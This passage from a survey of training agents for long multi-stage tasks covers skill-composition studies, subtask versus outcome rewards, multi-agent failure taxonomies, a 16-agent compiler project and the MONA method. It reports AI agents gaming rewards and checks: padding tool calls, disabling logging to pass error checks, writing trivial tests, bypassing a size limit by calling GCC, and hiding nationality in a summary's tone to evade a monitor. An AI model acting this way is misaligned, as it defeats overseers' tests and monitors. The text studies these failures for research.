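Suppose the robot grasps the cup 95% of the time, but holds it upright in only 60% of those cases. It pours successfully 95% of the time from an upright cup and 20% of the time from a tilted one. Its success rate on the whole task is then 0.95 × (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 62%. Multiplying the two 95% success rates measured during practice would give about 90%.

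The trainer can fix this by changing either skill. Practising pouring from the positions where the grasping skill actually leaves the cup might raise success with tilted cups from 20% to 85%, which brings the whole task to 86%. Alternatively, the trainer can reward the grasping skill for ending with the cup upright. If it then does so 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 87% of the time. This extra reward works like Dietterich's pseudo-rewards for good exit states. Skill chaining has a similar effect because each skill's subgoal is to reach a state from which the next skill can start.

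Both remedies have drawbacks in a longer chain. If the pouring skill is trained to start from more positions, it may also finish in more positions, and the next skill then has to work from those. Rewarding the grasping skill for an upright cup makes it harder to reuse in other tasks. In the database job, a trainer could have the agent practice the migration script on schemas it designed itself, including the awkward ones, but would have to keep replacing them as the agent changes.

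Some skills have to run at the same time instead of one after another. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) gives the example of Pacman, where an agent must collect food while avoiding ghosts. An agent that uses one skill at a time can only alternate between the two. The paper's method learns each skill once, then reuses the skills by training a separate function to combine them. This took less training than learning the whole task from scratch.

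### How much practice at combining is enough?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, measured how well practice on very short combinations of skills transfers to longer ones. They taught 25 invented functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function changed a string, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and had an uninformative name such as func_16. The model saw the definitions only while writing worked solutions. Yuan and colleagues then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to memorise what each function did.

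Next, they trained copies of this model on either single functions or nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). They trained some copies with GRPO, using a reward for the correct final string, and another with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate its own correct solutions. They then tested the copies on functions that the model knew but had not practised in this second stage.

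| Second stage of training | One function | Two nested | Three nested | Four nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | About 90% | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| GRPO on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | About 15% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |

The score in the first row is too low for compounding errors to explain. If its errors were independent, a model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time would get 81% of pairs right, but this one got fewer than 25%. Yuan and colleagues examined the mistakes and found that models often ignored the nesting or misunderstood how the functions related. These mistakes became much rarer after GRPO training on pairs, and 55% of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

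Practice on pairs also improved accuracy on problems with three and four functions, but accuracy was lower than it would be if errors on each function were independent. In that case, 64% accuracy on two functions would mean 80% on each, and therefore 51% on three and 41% on four. The model reached 27% and about 15%. If each additional function kept halving the accuracy, the model would solve only about 0.2% of problems with ten.

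The ability to combine skills carried over to another kind of problem. After GRPO training on combinations of string functions, a model reached 35% on three-level problems in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, without having practised any combined Countdown problems. This worked only if the model had already learned the basic Countdown skills.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied two skills: recalling facts learned in training and using new facts given in the prompt. They invented biographies so that no model could have seen the facts before the study. A question that requires both skills might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall who the editor's partner is and what that partner does for a living.

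They first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B supervised fine-tuning, either on the two skills separately or on combined questions. The tests included familiar sequences of relations, new sequences of familiar relations, and sequences with a relation that had never appeared in a training question:

| Supervised fine-tuning on | Familiar sequences | New sequences | Unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills, separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
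| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The separate skills did not combine by themselves. Models trained on one kind of question answered 94% of familiar recall questions and 99% of familiar reading questions, but the model trained on both answered only 35% of the combined ones. Training on combined questions worked far better, except when a question contained an unfamiliar relation. Accuracy on those questions dropped to 18.4%, or possibly to 7.8%, the figure given in an appendix to the paper.

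Cheng and colleagues then trained several models with GRPO on 12,800 combined questions, about 7% of the full set. The model that first learned both skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy on all three tests. Models that learned only one of the skills did not generalise well. Models that started with a small number of combined questions gained almost nothing, although their accuracy before GRPO was similar. In another comparison, Cheng and colleagues matched the number of examples and reasoning steps in the supervised stage, and starting with separate skills still gave the better result after GRPO.

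Once the model had both skills, training on just 50 combined questions noticeably improved its accuracy, whether through GRPO or more supervised fine-tuning. GRPO helped most with unfamiliar relations, where it more than doubled the accuracy that supervised fine-tuning reached on the same questions.

However, the skills that Cheng and colleagues call atomic already involved several steps. The separate recall and reading questions each required two to five, so the model had practised linking one fact to the next. It still had to learn only to switch between memory and the prompt within one chain of steps. A model that has never linked two steps might need far more than 50 examples.

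This result seems to favour separate training, while the result from He and colleagues favours training on the whole. Cheng and colleagues' best model was trained on the skills separately and then on combining them. He and colleagues did not test this order, because their single-operation version had no combined training. In all three studies, models trained only on separate skills did badly on combinations, and models improved once reinforcement learning rewarded them for complete combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same failure in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on each of two skills but almost always failed to solve problems that needed both.

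There is less agreement on whether reinforcement learning can teach combination from scratch. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) support Yuan and colleagues. They trained a small test model on chains of symbol replacements, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, even when given many more attempts.

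*Select and Improve* (2026) found a case where separately trained skills did not combine. Its problems are chains of algebra exercises in which each exercise uses the previous answer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five exercises worked well if the earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual exercises.

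The starting difficulty may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could probably solve some of the time before training on them. A model that starts with chains of three to five may never succeed, and then every GRPO group provides no training signal. A few worked examples would then help mainly by producing the first successes.

### Combining skills without further training

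An agent can also pick up skills from examples in its prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 open models could combine such skills, using nine tasks that each combine two simple ones. In one, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the words". Given both symbols, a model should turn "Rich Humble" into "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each simple task and a few of the combined task, in random order.

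More examples of the combined task helped, as expected, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at combining them. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often did only one of the two tasks, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that task. They seemed to treat the examples as alternatives to imitate instead of parts of one procedure.

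Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not solve the problem. A model might correctly replace the words in "Grow Respect" with their opposites to get "Shrink Disrespect", but then replace them with their opposites again instead of just swapping them. Liu and colleagues therefore labelled the steps in each example to show where it belonged in the combined task. An example of swapping began with "Step 1: ???", followed by the input as step 2 and the output as step 3. Given 30 examples of each simple task and two of the combined one, the 12 models averaged 63.6% with plain examples, 66.7% with intermediate results and 73.4% with labelled steps.

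Another way to combine two skills is to call the model twice. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025) tested this on models that read both images and text. Developers usually build these models by adding vision to an existing language model, so the visual and language skills come from different stages of training. In one test, the model had to solve a written problem shown as an image. It either answered directly, or first transcribed the text and then solved the problem from the transcription in a second call.

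All seven models had a higher average score with two calls. LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B rose from 18.9% to 41.1% and Llama 3.2 11B from 55.4% to 74.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained only 0.4 points. The gains were smallest for the Molmo and Qwen models, whose training data included similar combined material, such as maths problems in images or scanned forms. This fits the finding that training on combinations of skills helps, though Ontalvilla and colleagues did not vary the training data.

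An orchestrator that delegates to subagents divides skills between calls in the same way, so it may not need one model to combine them in a single answer. But each call has to work on its own. When Molmo-7B had to count objects in an image, its average accuracy fell from 58.6% with one call to 24.6% with two. The second call required counting items in a text list, and the model got only 38% right even when Ontalvilla and colleagues gave it a correct list. Dividing the task made the model use a skill that it did not need when it answered in one call.

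### The distance to real agent work

He and colleagues also ran their comparison on tool use, with questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 requests that each needed one function call, and another on 300 requests that each needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. They found the same asymmetry on 300 test questions. However, the model writes all the calls at once and never sees a result, so no call depends on what an earlier one returned. Training on single calls also rewards the model for stopping after one, and this habit alone could make it fail requests that need several.

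In the data-structure experiments, the model likewise works through the whole sequence in one answer, with no outside help. Errors should compound less for an agent that can repair its mistakes, but coverage shift may be worse, because a half-finished software project can be in far more states than a list of numbers. The experimental tasks are also much shorter than agent tasks. The longest sequences in the experiments by He and colleagues had 30 simple operations, whereas an agent task with ten stages of 40 turns has 400 turns, each with its own reasoning and output. The models in the training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies use as agents.

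All these experiments also use tasks that someone has already divided into known skills. A designer can write a question for every pair of string functions, but in a real project it may be unclear which skills a stage needs or where the stage ends.

He et al. recommend training on tasks with several steps and a checkable result, rather than only on isolated skills. For the ten-stage database job, training on all ten stages at once would again produce too few successes, but training on pairs of stages would not. An agent that completes each stage half the time completes two in a row 25% of the time, so only about 10% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and give GRPO nothing to learn from. Judging by how quickly accuracy fell in the experiment by Yuan et al., though, the agent would then need to practice longer sequences of stages before it could be relied on for all ten.

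## Which failures of the whole task do subtask rewards miss?

Even an agent that has practised long sequences can pass the check on all ten stages of the database job and still leave the shop broken. If the trainer rewards only the stages, that attempt gets the highest possible score.

### When every part passes

Let c₁ to c₁₀ be the checks on the ten stages and W the check on the finished shop, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Subtask rewards miss the attempts in which every c is 1 and W is 0. Their share of the attempts that pass every stage is

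h = P(W = 0 | c₁ = c₂ = … = c₁₀ = 1)

If the shop never works when a stage has failed, its overall success rate is P(all stages pass) × (1 − h), where h is the fraction of attempts passing every stage in which the shop still doesn't work. Suppose that all ten stages pass in 60 of 100 attempts, and the shop works in 45. Then h is 15/60, or 25%. More training on the stages could make all 100 attempts pass every stage, but if h stayed the same, the shop would still work in only 75 of them. The stage rewards would then give GRPO no training signal, because every stage would pass in every rollout.

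The value of h depends on what the checks cover. If the check on the migration script also ran the rewritten queries, a mismatch in column names would count as a failed stage. In principle, a trainer can turn any failure of the whole task into a subtask failure by adding a test, but the trainer has to know what to test for, and often learns that only after a job has failed.

This problem differs from coverage shift, where a part fails its own check in situations that training rarely included. It also differs from the cost of recursive optimality, where the whole task may succeed but take longer than it should. Six causes can produce it:

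| Cause | Example in the database job | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible assumptions | The conversion stores prices in cents, and the queries read them as dollars | Integration tests, which run several parts together |
| A requirement that belongs to no part | Each stage takes an hour, but the shop can close for only six | A separate test of the whole job |
| A wrong split | One agent renumbers the customers while another converts orders that refer to the old numbers | A different division of the work |
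| Errors too small to fail a check | Each stage may lose 0.5% of the records, so ten stages may lose 4.9% | A limit on the total error |
| Overwritten shared files | Two agents edit one settings file, and the second deletes the first one's change | Locks, and rerunning old tests after every change |
| Tests that the agent can game | The agent turns off logging to pass a check for errors in the log | Better tests, and a reward that depends on the whole job |

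### What studies of failed systems have counted

Most of the evidence on these causes comes from running systems, not from training them. Many researchers start from MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *MASIF* (2026), Cemri and colleagues analysed 1,642 traces, or records of attempts, from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three categories: problems in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in verification.

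Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With so few traces, this is weak evidence about the rarer kinds of failure. Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model judge to label large numbers of traces, but the agreement between human annotators does not measure the judge's accuracy.

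MAST counts any attempt in which the system misses its objective, including those where a part plainly failed, so its totals cannot give a value for h. Its verification category comes closest to the failures h measures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an example from a pipeline of forecasting agents. The later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found substantive evidence. A reward for producing a forecast in the right format would have counted this as a success.

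Errors can also arise when agents pass information to each other. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports that another system, AgentAsk, sorts these errors into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. In the database job, these might be a missing password, a column name that two agents understand differently, a garbled file, and a request that the receiving agent lacks the tools to carry out.

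More of these failures can arise when each agent keeps its own context. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes the category "delegation without integration", whose nearest equivalent in MAST is ignoring another agent's input. A subagent could earn its full subtask reward for a correct report that the orchestrator never uses. Another category, "scope distortion", is closest to disobeying the task specification. If an orchestrator asks for something narrower than the user wanted, the subagent can follow its instructions exactly and still leave part of the user's task undone.

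How often splitting a task wrongly causes failure varies widely between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed cases from three systems by hand. It attributes 34.48% of the failures in AutoGen-Code to decomposition errors, and none of those in RCLAgent or SWE-Agent. The percentages for AutoGen-Code match counts out of 29, with 10 decomposition errors, so the sample was probably small. The systems also do different tasks, which may explain the difference as much as how the agents divide them.

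Small errors are harder to count because many of them do no harm. *MASIF* examines errors that do not decide the result by themselves, in both successful and failed attempts, and traces how later steps absorb them or pass them on. It cites Xie and colleagues (2026) on cascades, in which a minor error grows as agents keep reusing the same context. The same small mistake can therefore precede success in one rollout and failure in another, so an outcome reward penalises it only on average. A subtask reward whose check tolerates the mistake does not penalise it at all.

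No classification covers every failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared its own list of 65 failure types with MAST and judged that 39 of 50 randomly chosen failures did not fit any MAST category. A second method found 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. Part of the gap exists because the paper also covers problems that developers reported on GitHub while building and maintaining these systems. The paper acknowledges that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

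### Sixteen agents and one kernel

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes several of these failures in detail within a single project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch in Rust, with the goal of compiling the Linux kernel. The agents all ran Claude Opus 4.6, which was new when the account appeared in February 2026. Over two weeks, they used nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 of computation, and produced 100,000 lines of code.

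Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and, with no orchestrator, chose what to do next, usually the most obvious remaining problem. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose again. An agent then merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and removed its claim.

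This worked well while the project had many separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of its test suite, the agents moved on to compiling small open-source programs, one each. They got stuck when they started on the kernel. The claims prevented two agents from taking the same named task, but compiling the kernel was a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

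Carlini solved this with a new test that split the kernel by file. It compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in that second group. If it failed, the test could move more files over to GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

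Suppose that 10 of 1,000 files trigger bugs. A kernel compiled entirely with the new compiler always fails, and any file could be the cause. If the new compiler handles a random 5% of the files, the kernel works about 60% of the time, and each failure narrows the search to 50 files. But if two files fail only in combination, a random selection includes both in only about one build in 400. Carlini found pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which are the project's clearest example of parts that pass while the whole fails. Tracking them down required a further technique, delta debugging.

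The method needs a reliable substitute for every part. In the database job, the old shop is a partial substitute because it can answer the same queries as the new shop. A project that builds something new may have none.

Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added continuous integration, which reruns existing tests whenever an agent submits a change, and enforced it strictly. This let the agents test their work better, but Carlini gives no figures for breakages before and after. The tests could reject a bad change, but the agents still had to write one that worked. Carlini reports that when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke existing functionality.

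Other problems came from requirements on the compiler's output as a whole. When Linux starts on an ordinary PC, part of the kernel has to run in an old 16-bit mode. The agents' compiler could produce 16-bit code in which each instruction was correct, but the code took up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The agents got around the limit by calling GCC for this step, which Carlini describes as cheating. This workaround would still have earned a reward for a working kernel, so outcome rewards also miss any requirement their tests leave out.

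Carlini also assigned some agents work that no single-feature test measured, such as removing duplicate code, improving the design and making the compiled programs efficient. Those programs were still less efficient than the ones GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Willison (2026) summarises a review of the code by the compiler engineer Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed but argued that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation.

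Carlini changed the tests and the way the agents worked, but did not train the model. In training, a reward for passing individual tests would already have been almost at its maximum when the agents reached the kernel.

### Milestone scores and finished jobs

Agents with a high average milestone score can have almost any job completion rate. If a job has k milestones and agents pass an average share m of them, the share of attempts that pass all k is between max(0, 1 − k(1 − m)) and m. With ten milestones and an average of 90%, the range is 0% to 90%. If each milestone had a 90% pass rate, independent of the others, agents would pass all ten in 34.9% of attempts.

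At one extreme, an agent completes all ten stages in nine out of ten attempts and none in the remaining one. At the other, an agent always completes nine stages and fails one. Both have an average milestone score of 90% and would earn the same average subtask reward, but the second never delivers a working shop. Even a perfect milestone score sets only an upper limit on success, because h may be above zero.

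The agent trained with Lean4AgenticRL passed five of the six stages of one terminal task but still failed the task. *ProST* reports scores on AppWorld, where a task counts as complete only if the final state of the simulated apps passes every handwritten test. AppWorld groups its 750 tasks into 250 scenarios, about three each, and also measures how often an agent completes every task in a scenario. For comparison, the last column of this table gives the scenario completion rate expected if the three results were independent.

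| Team and training | Tasks completed | Whole scenarios completed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.6% | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| 7B, subtasks added gradually | 30.4% | 19.6% | 2.8% |
| 14B, ordinary fine-tuning | 35.7% | 26.8% | 4.5% |
| 14B, subtasks added gradually | 42.3% | 26.8% | 7.6% |

Adding subtasks gradually narrowed the gap between the two scores from 16.7 to 10.8 points for the smaller team. For the larger team, the gap grew from 8.9 to 15.5 points, because the team completed more tasks but no more scenarios overall. In all four cases, the team completed far more scenarios than it would have if its success on each task were independent of the others, so it tended to complete either all of a scenario's tasks or few of them.

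The tasks in a scenario are related requests rather than stages of one job, so the agent does not have to make their results fit together. The comparison therefore measures consistency, and a score for integration could be lower. It still shows that multiplying success rates can give an estimate that is far too low, as well as one that is too high.

### Searching for outputs that succeed locally and fail downstream

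*MASPO*, which tunes prompts and leaves the model weights unchanged, directly checks for conflicts between subtasks and the whole task. A language-model judge compares the results of each new prompt with those of the old one. A win counts for 0.4 on the agent's own output, 0.4 on the outputs of the agents that read it, and 0.2 on the final answer.

Suppose one prompt improves the agent's own output but makes both later results worse, while another makes the agent's own output worse but improves both later results. The first scores 0.4 and the second 0.6, so *MASPO* ranks the second higher. If the judge evaluated only the agent's own output, the first would score 1 and the second 0.

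In a misalignment case, the new prompt wins the first comparison but loses the final one, or loses with any agent that reads its output. *MASPO* stores these cases and shows some of them to the model that writes the next prompts. The share of misalignment cases fell as the search went on.

The experiments used a chain of four Qwen3-8B agents that alternately solved a problem and criticised the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and judged the prompts. These are the average scores on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming:

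| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 65.3 |
| Judging only the agent's own output | 67.8 |
| All three comparisons, without showing misalignment cases | 69.7 |
| Full method | 70.4 |

Judging the later results as well as the agent's own output raised the score on all six benchmarks. The evidence that showing the misalignment cases helps is weaker, because the gain of 0.7 points comes entirely from the science benchmark, GPQA, where the score rose from 52.5 to 58.1. The average on the other five benchmarks was slightly higher without these cases.

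The definition of misalignment can also include cases where the system succeeded, because the judge has to prefer one answer even if both are correct. When the judge compares an agent's own outputs in mathematics, its instructions already tell it to pick the one more likely to lead to a correct final answer. A misalignment case may therefore show that the judge predicted badly, not that the agent met a local goal in a way that hurt the system. When Qwen3-8B replaced Gemini as both prompt writer and judge, the full method's average fell to 67.7.

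### How agents game rewards for parts

In the causes so far, the agent passes the subtask's test, but the test leaves something out. Training can make this worse because it favours whatever passes the test most easily. Zhang lists several ways this happens, including pseudo-parallelism, where an orchestrator starts subagents just to collect a bonus for starting them.

Subtask rewards can also miss redundant tool calls. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every tool call that runs without an error earns 0.1. An agent that needs three calls to answer correctly gets 1.3 points. If it adds 17 useless calls, it gets 3.0. If it makes 20 calls and answers wrongly, it gets 2.0, which is still more than it gets for answering correctly with only the necessary calls.

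Messages between agents can become padded in a similar way. If a judge gives each message partial credit for the points the message covers, longer messages have more chances to earn credit. Zhang says this has happened in systems where agents debate. The Debate-as-Reward method addresses this by basing the reward on whether the debate reaches a resolution rather than on message length.

The judge can also become unreliable. When it comes from the same family of models as the agent, Zhang warns, the two can drift together until the judge's scores carry no information. An agent that habitually fails to check for duplicate records may then get high marks from a judge that also fails to check for them. Zhang found that researchers have mostly built benchmarks that diagnose this drift but don't prevent it. One exception is CriticLean, which trains the judge by reinforcement learning, with Lean's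 formal checker as the reference. That works for statements that a program can verify, but not for the quality of a database schema.

A trainer who looks only at whether the success rate rises can miss gaming. The Lean4AgenticRL agent that learned to fool the judge of its stages still solved more tasks than before training.

Zhang suggests that each added reward gives an agent one more thing to exploit, and notes that methods with many added rewards tend to report smaller gains than methods with few. He presents this as a hypothesis because the methods have different baselines and tasks.

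### Tying the subtask reward to the whole

A trainer can add the outcome reward, with some weight w, to the subtask rewards. This discourages gaming only if gaming lowers the weighted outcome reward by more than it raises the subtask rewards. Suppose that fooling one stage's test raises its pass rate from 50% to 95% but lowers the success rate of the whole job from 20% to 10%. The agent gains 0.45 in subtask reward and loses 0.1 × w in outcome reward, so w must be above 4.5 to discourage gaming. If the whole job succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts, gaming can lower the weighted outcome reward by at most w/1,024, and w would have to be above 460 to offset the same gain. An outcome reward of ordinary size therefore gives little protection at the start of training, when the trainer relies on subtask rewards most.

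The other option is to give the subtask reward only if the whole task succeeds. Zhang reports that MATPO and another system, Agent Lightning, make the reward for tool use depend on the final result to discourage redundant calls. In the example above, a wrong answer would no longer earn 2.0 points. But if each call still earned its own bonus, the agent with 17 useless calls and a correct answer would keep its 3.0 points. To prevent this, the trainer would also have to cap the bonus or penalize calls.

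A conditional reward adds nothing to the outcome reward for required stages. If the shop cannot work unless all ten stages pass, every stage has passed whenever the reward is given, so each stage receives the outcome reward. This brings back the shortage of successes and the problem of dividing credit among the stages. Conditional rewards are more useful for parts the job can succeed without, such as a single search or an extra check, because they can distinguish the parts that passed from those that did not.

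Lean4AgenticRL compromises by always giving extra reward for passing a stage, but never enough to make up for failing the whole task. Ranking success above failure in this way gives no protection when every rollout in a group fails.

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. *MASPO* directly compares judging parts alone to judging them together with the whole, but only for prompts. For training weights, Hong and colleagues report only one mixture of local and final rewards. Sun and colleagues' searchers collapsed under a final reward alone, which gives some support for mixing. MATPO's results do not isolate the effect of conditional rewards.

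The right weight also changes during training, as the agent completes the whole task more often and gaming the subtask rewards loses it more reward. Zhang found no work in his review that adjusts the weights automatically in response to what happens in training, and developers set them by hand instead.

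## Does rewarding short steps make long-task agents safer?

An agent can fool the check on a single stage, or it can prepare an exploit at one stage and use it at another. Suppose the agent in the database job writes the tests for its migration script before it writes the script. Easy tests earn nothing extra at first, but they make the script more likely to pass, so an agent trained on the total reward has a reason to write them. An agent rewarded only for how good each step looks to a judge does not, because its reward for the tests doesn't depend on what later happens to the script. This is the main safety argument for rewarding short steps. Supporters add that people can check a short step more easily than the result of weeks of work.

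### Judging work in pieces

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. A person answers a question with a model's help, for example by splitting it into smaller questions, putting those to the model and combining the answers. The model is then trained to imitate these joint answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. If the person combines two answers each time and neither the person nor the model makes mistakes, after five rounds the model can answer questions that break down into 32 of the simple ones it could answer at the start. The method uses no external reward function. Christiano and colleagues found that it learned complex behaviour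 efficiently, but they tested it only on algorithmic problems.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge its work quickly without having read the book. The summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. A person who checks a summary only against the summaries it was made from may also miss a clue that those left out.

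In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued more generally for supervising an AI system's process rather than its outcomes. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a sceptical post on the Alignment Forum, quotes their description of systems with "direct supervision of reasoning steps". The post argues that a readable list of steps shows what the developer hopes the system is doing, but does not ensure that the system is doing it. It then describes a stricter version, which it credits to Holden Karnofsky, in which no training signal may pass back through a period when the agent acted in the world and the consequences played out.

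### One step at a time, with approval for the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned that restriction into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA replaces all the future rewards in the training objective with a single number that an overseer supplies, so the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

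r_I(s₀,a₀) + r_A(s₀,a₀)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a model or a fixed rule. The training program cuts each rollout into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help.

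Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, whether they are thorough or easy. The script then earns 0.7 points for passing 70% of the thorough tests, or 1 point for passing all of the easy ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.7 with thorough tests and 2 with easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA gives 1 point for either set, so it doesn't push the agent towards easy tests, even if the overseer never notices how easy they are. If the overseer does notice and gives them less approval, MONA favours the thorough ones.

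Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Using a causal diagram of the training objective, they prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence both. The MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

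Approval plays the same role as the exit values in Dietterich's work on subtasks. MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the true value of the next state under that policy, and it does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the value under the expert's policy. But Optimas learns its local rewards from later results, which MONA doesn't allow because an early step that set up an exploit would then be rewarded for the exploit's results.

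### Three environments with an exploit built in

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a small Python problem and then writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted the list. Across ten runs per method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests. Farquhar and colleagues had to create an artificial starting point by telling the model to program badly, so that training had something to improve.

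The second environment simulates loan applications. The model summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that score, and ordinary training went well above it. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants, for whom the correct decision was rejection, in a more negative tone than Welsh ones. Swapping the nationalities and changing nothing else sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance, but not MONA's.

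The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

Another test checked whether the exploit needed two steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the summaries' tone influenced the untrained copy about as much as it influenced the agent, so the summary alone accounted for most of the effect. Later, the summaries helped the agent much more than they helped the copy, which suggests that the agent had learned both to write the code in its summaries and to read it.

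The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01. Pushing in one box takes 5 moves and earns 0.95, while blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes takes 15 moves and earns 1.85. Agents learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. MONA also corrected an agent that started out blocking the camera every time, so it does more than steer exploration away from the exploit.

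These experiments show that cutting off future rewards can prevent a multi-step exploit, because both methods received the same feedback in each main comparison. They are much weaker evidence about long tasks. Both language-model environments last two steps, and the longer environment is a toy grid. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of signalling, including coded opening bids, but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The comparison was inconclusive because there was no exploit for MONA to prevent.

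### The performance given up

MONA is meant to lose the reward it loses in the loan task, because that reward comes from using nationality. The method has a real drawback when the reward is right and a good plan looks bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Their environments all have a flawed reward, so they don't measure how much performance MONA would sacrifice on a task without that flaw.

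*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* predicts that rewarding short steps would have severe drawbacks for advanced systems. Suppose an agent designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be the right question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from many similar questions that would be useless. To reward it reliably, the overseer might have to redo much of the project. The agent would also be poor at taking steps just to find something out, because their value is hard to explain in advance.

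One reply is that people can usually judge a plan more easily than devise one, and the agent can explain its reasons before the overseer decides. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these explanations also give the agent more opportunity to mislead. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on current systems, whose exploits developers could still find and correct. Even according to the sceptical post, today's agents might lose nothing. All of these estimates are based on argument.

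### How much foresight does the overseer need?

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox by calculating perfect approval from a policy that behaves as intended, then adding random errors. The one-step agent mostly behaved well when the errors were small, but when they were large it often failed unless training also let it look several steps ahead at real rewards. Some horizons still gave good performance without the exploit, but looking further ahead brought the exploit back. Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval. Random errors may be easier to cope with than those of a human overseer, who could misjudge every schema in the same way.

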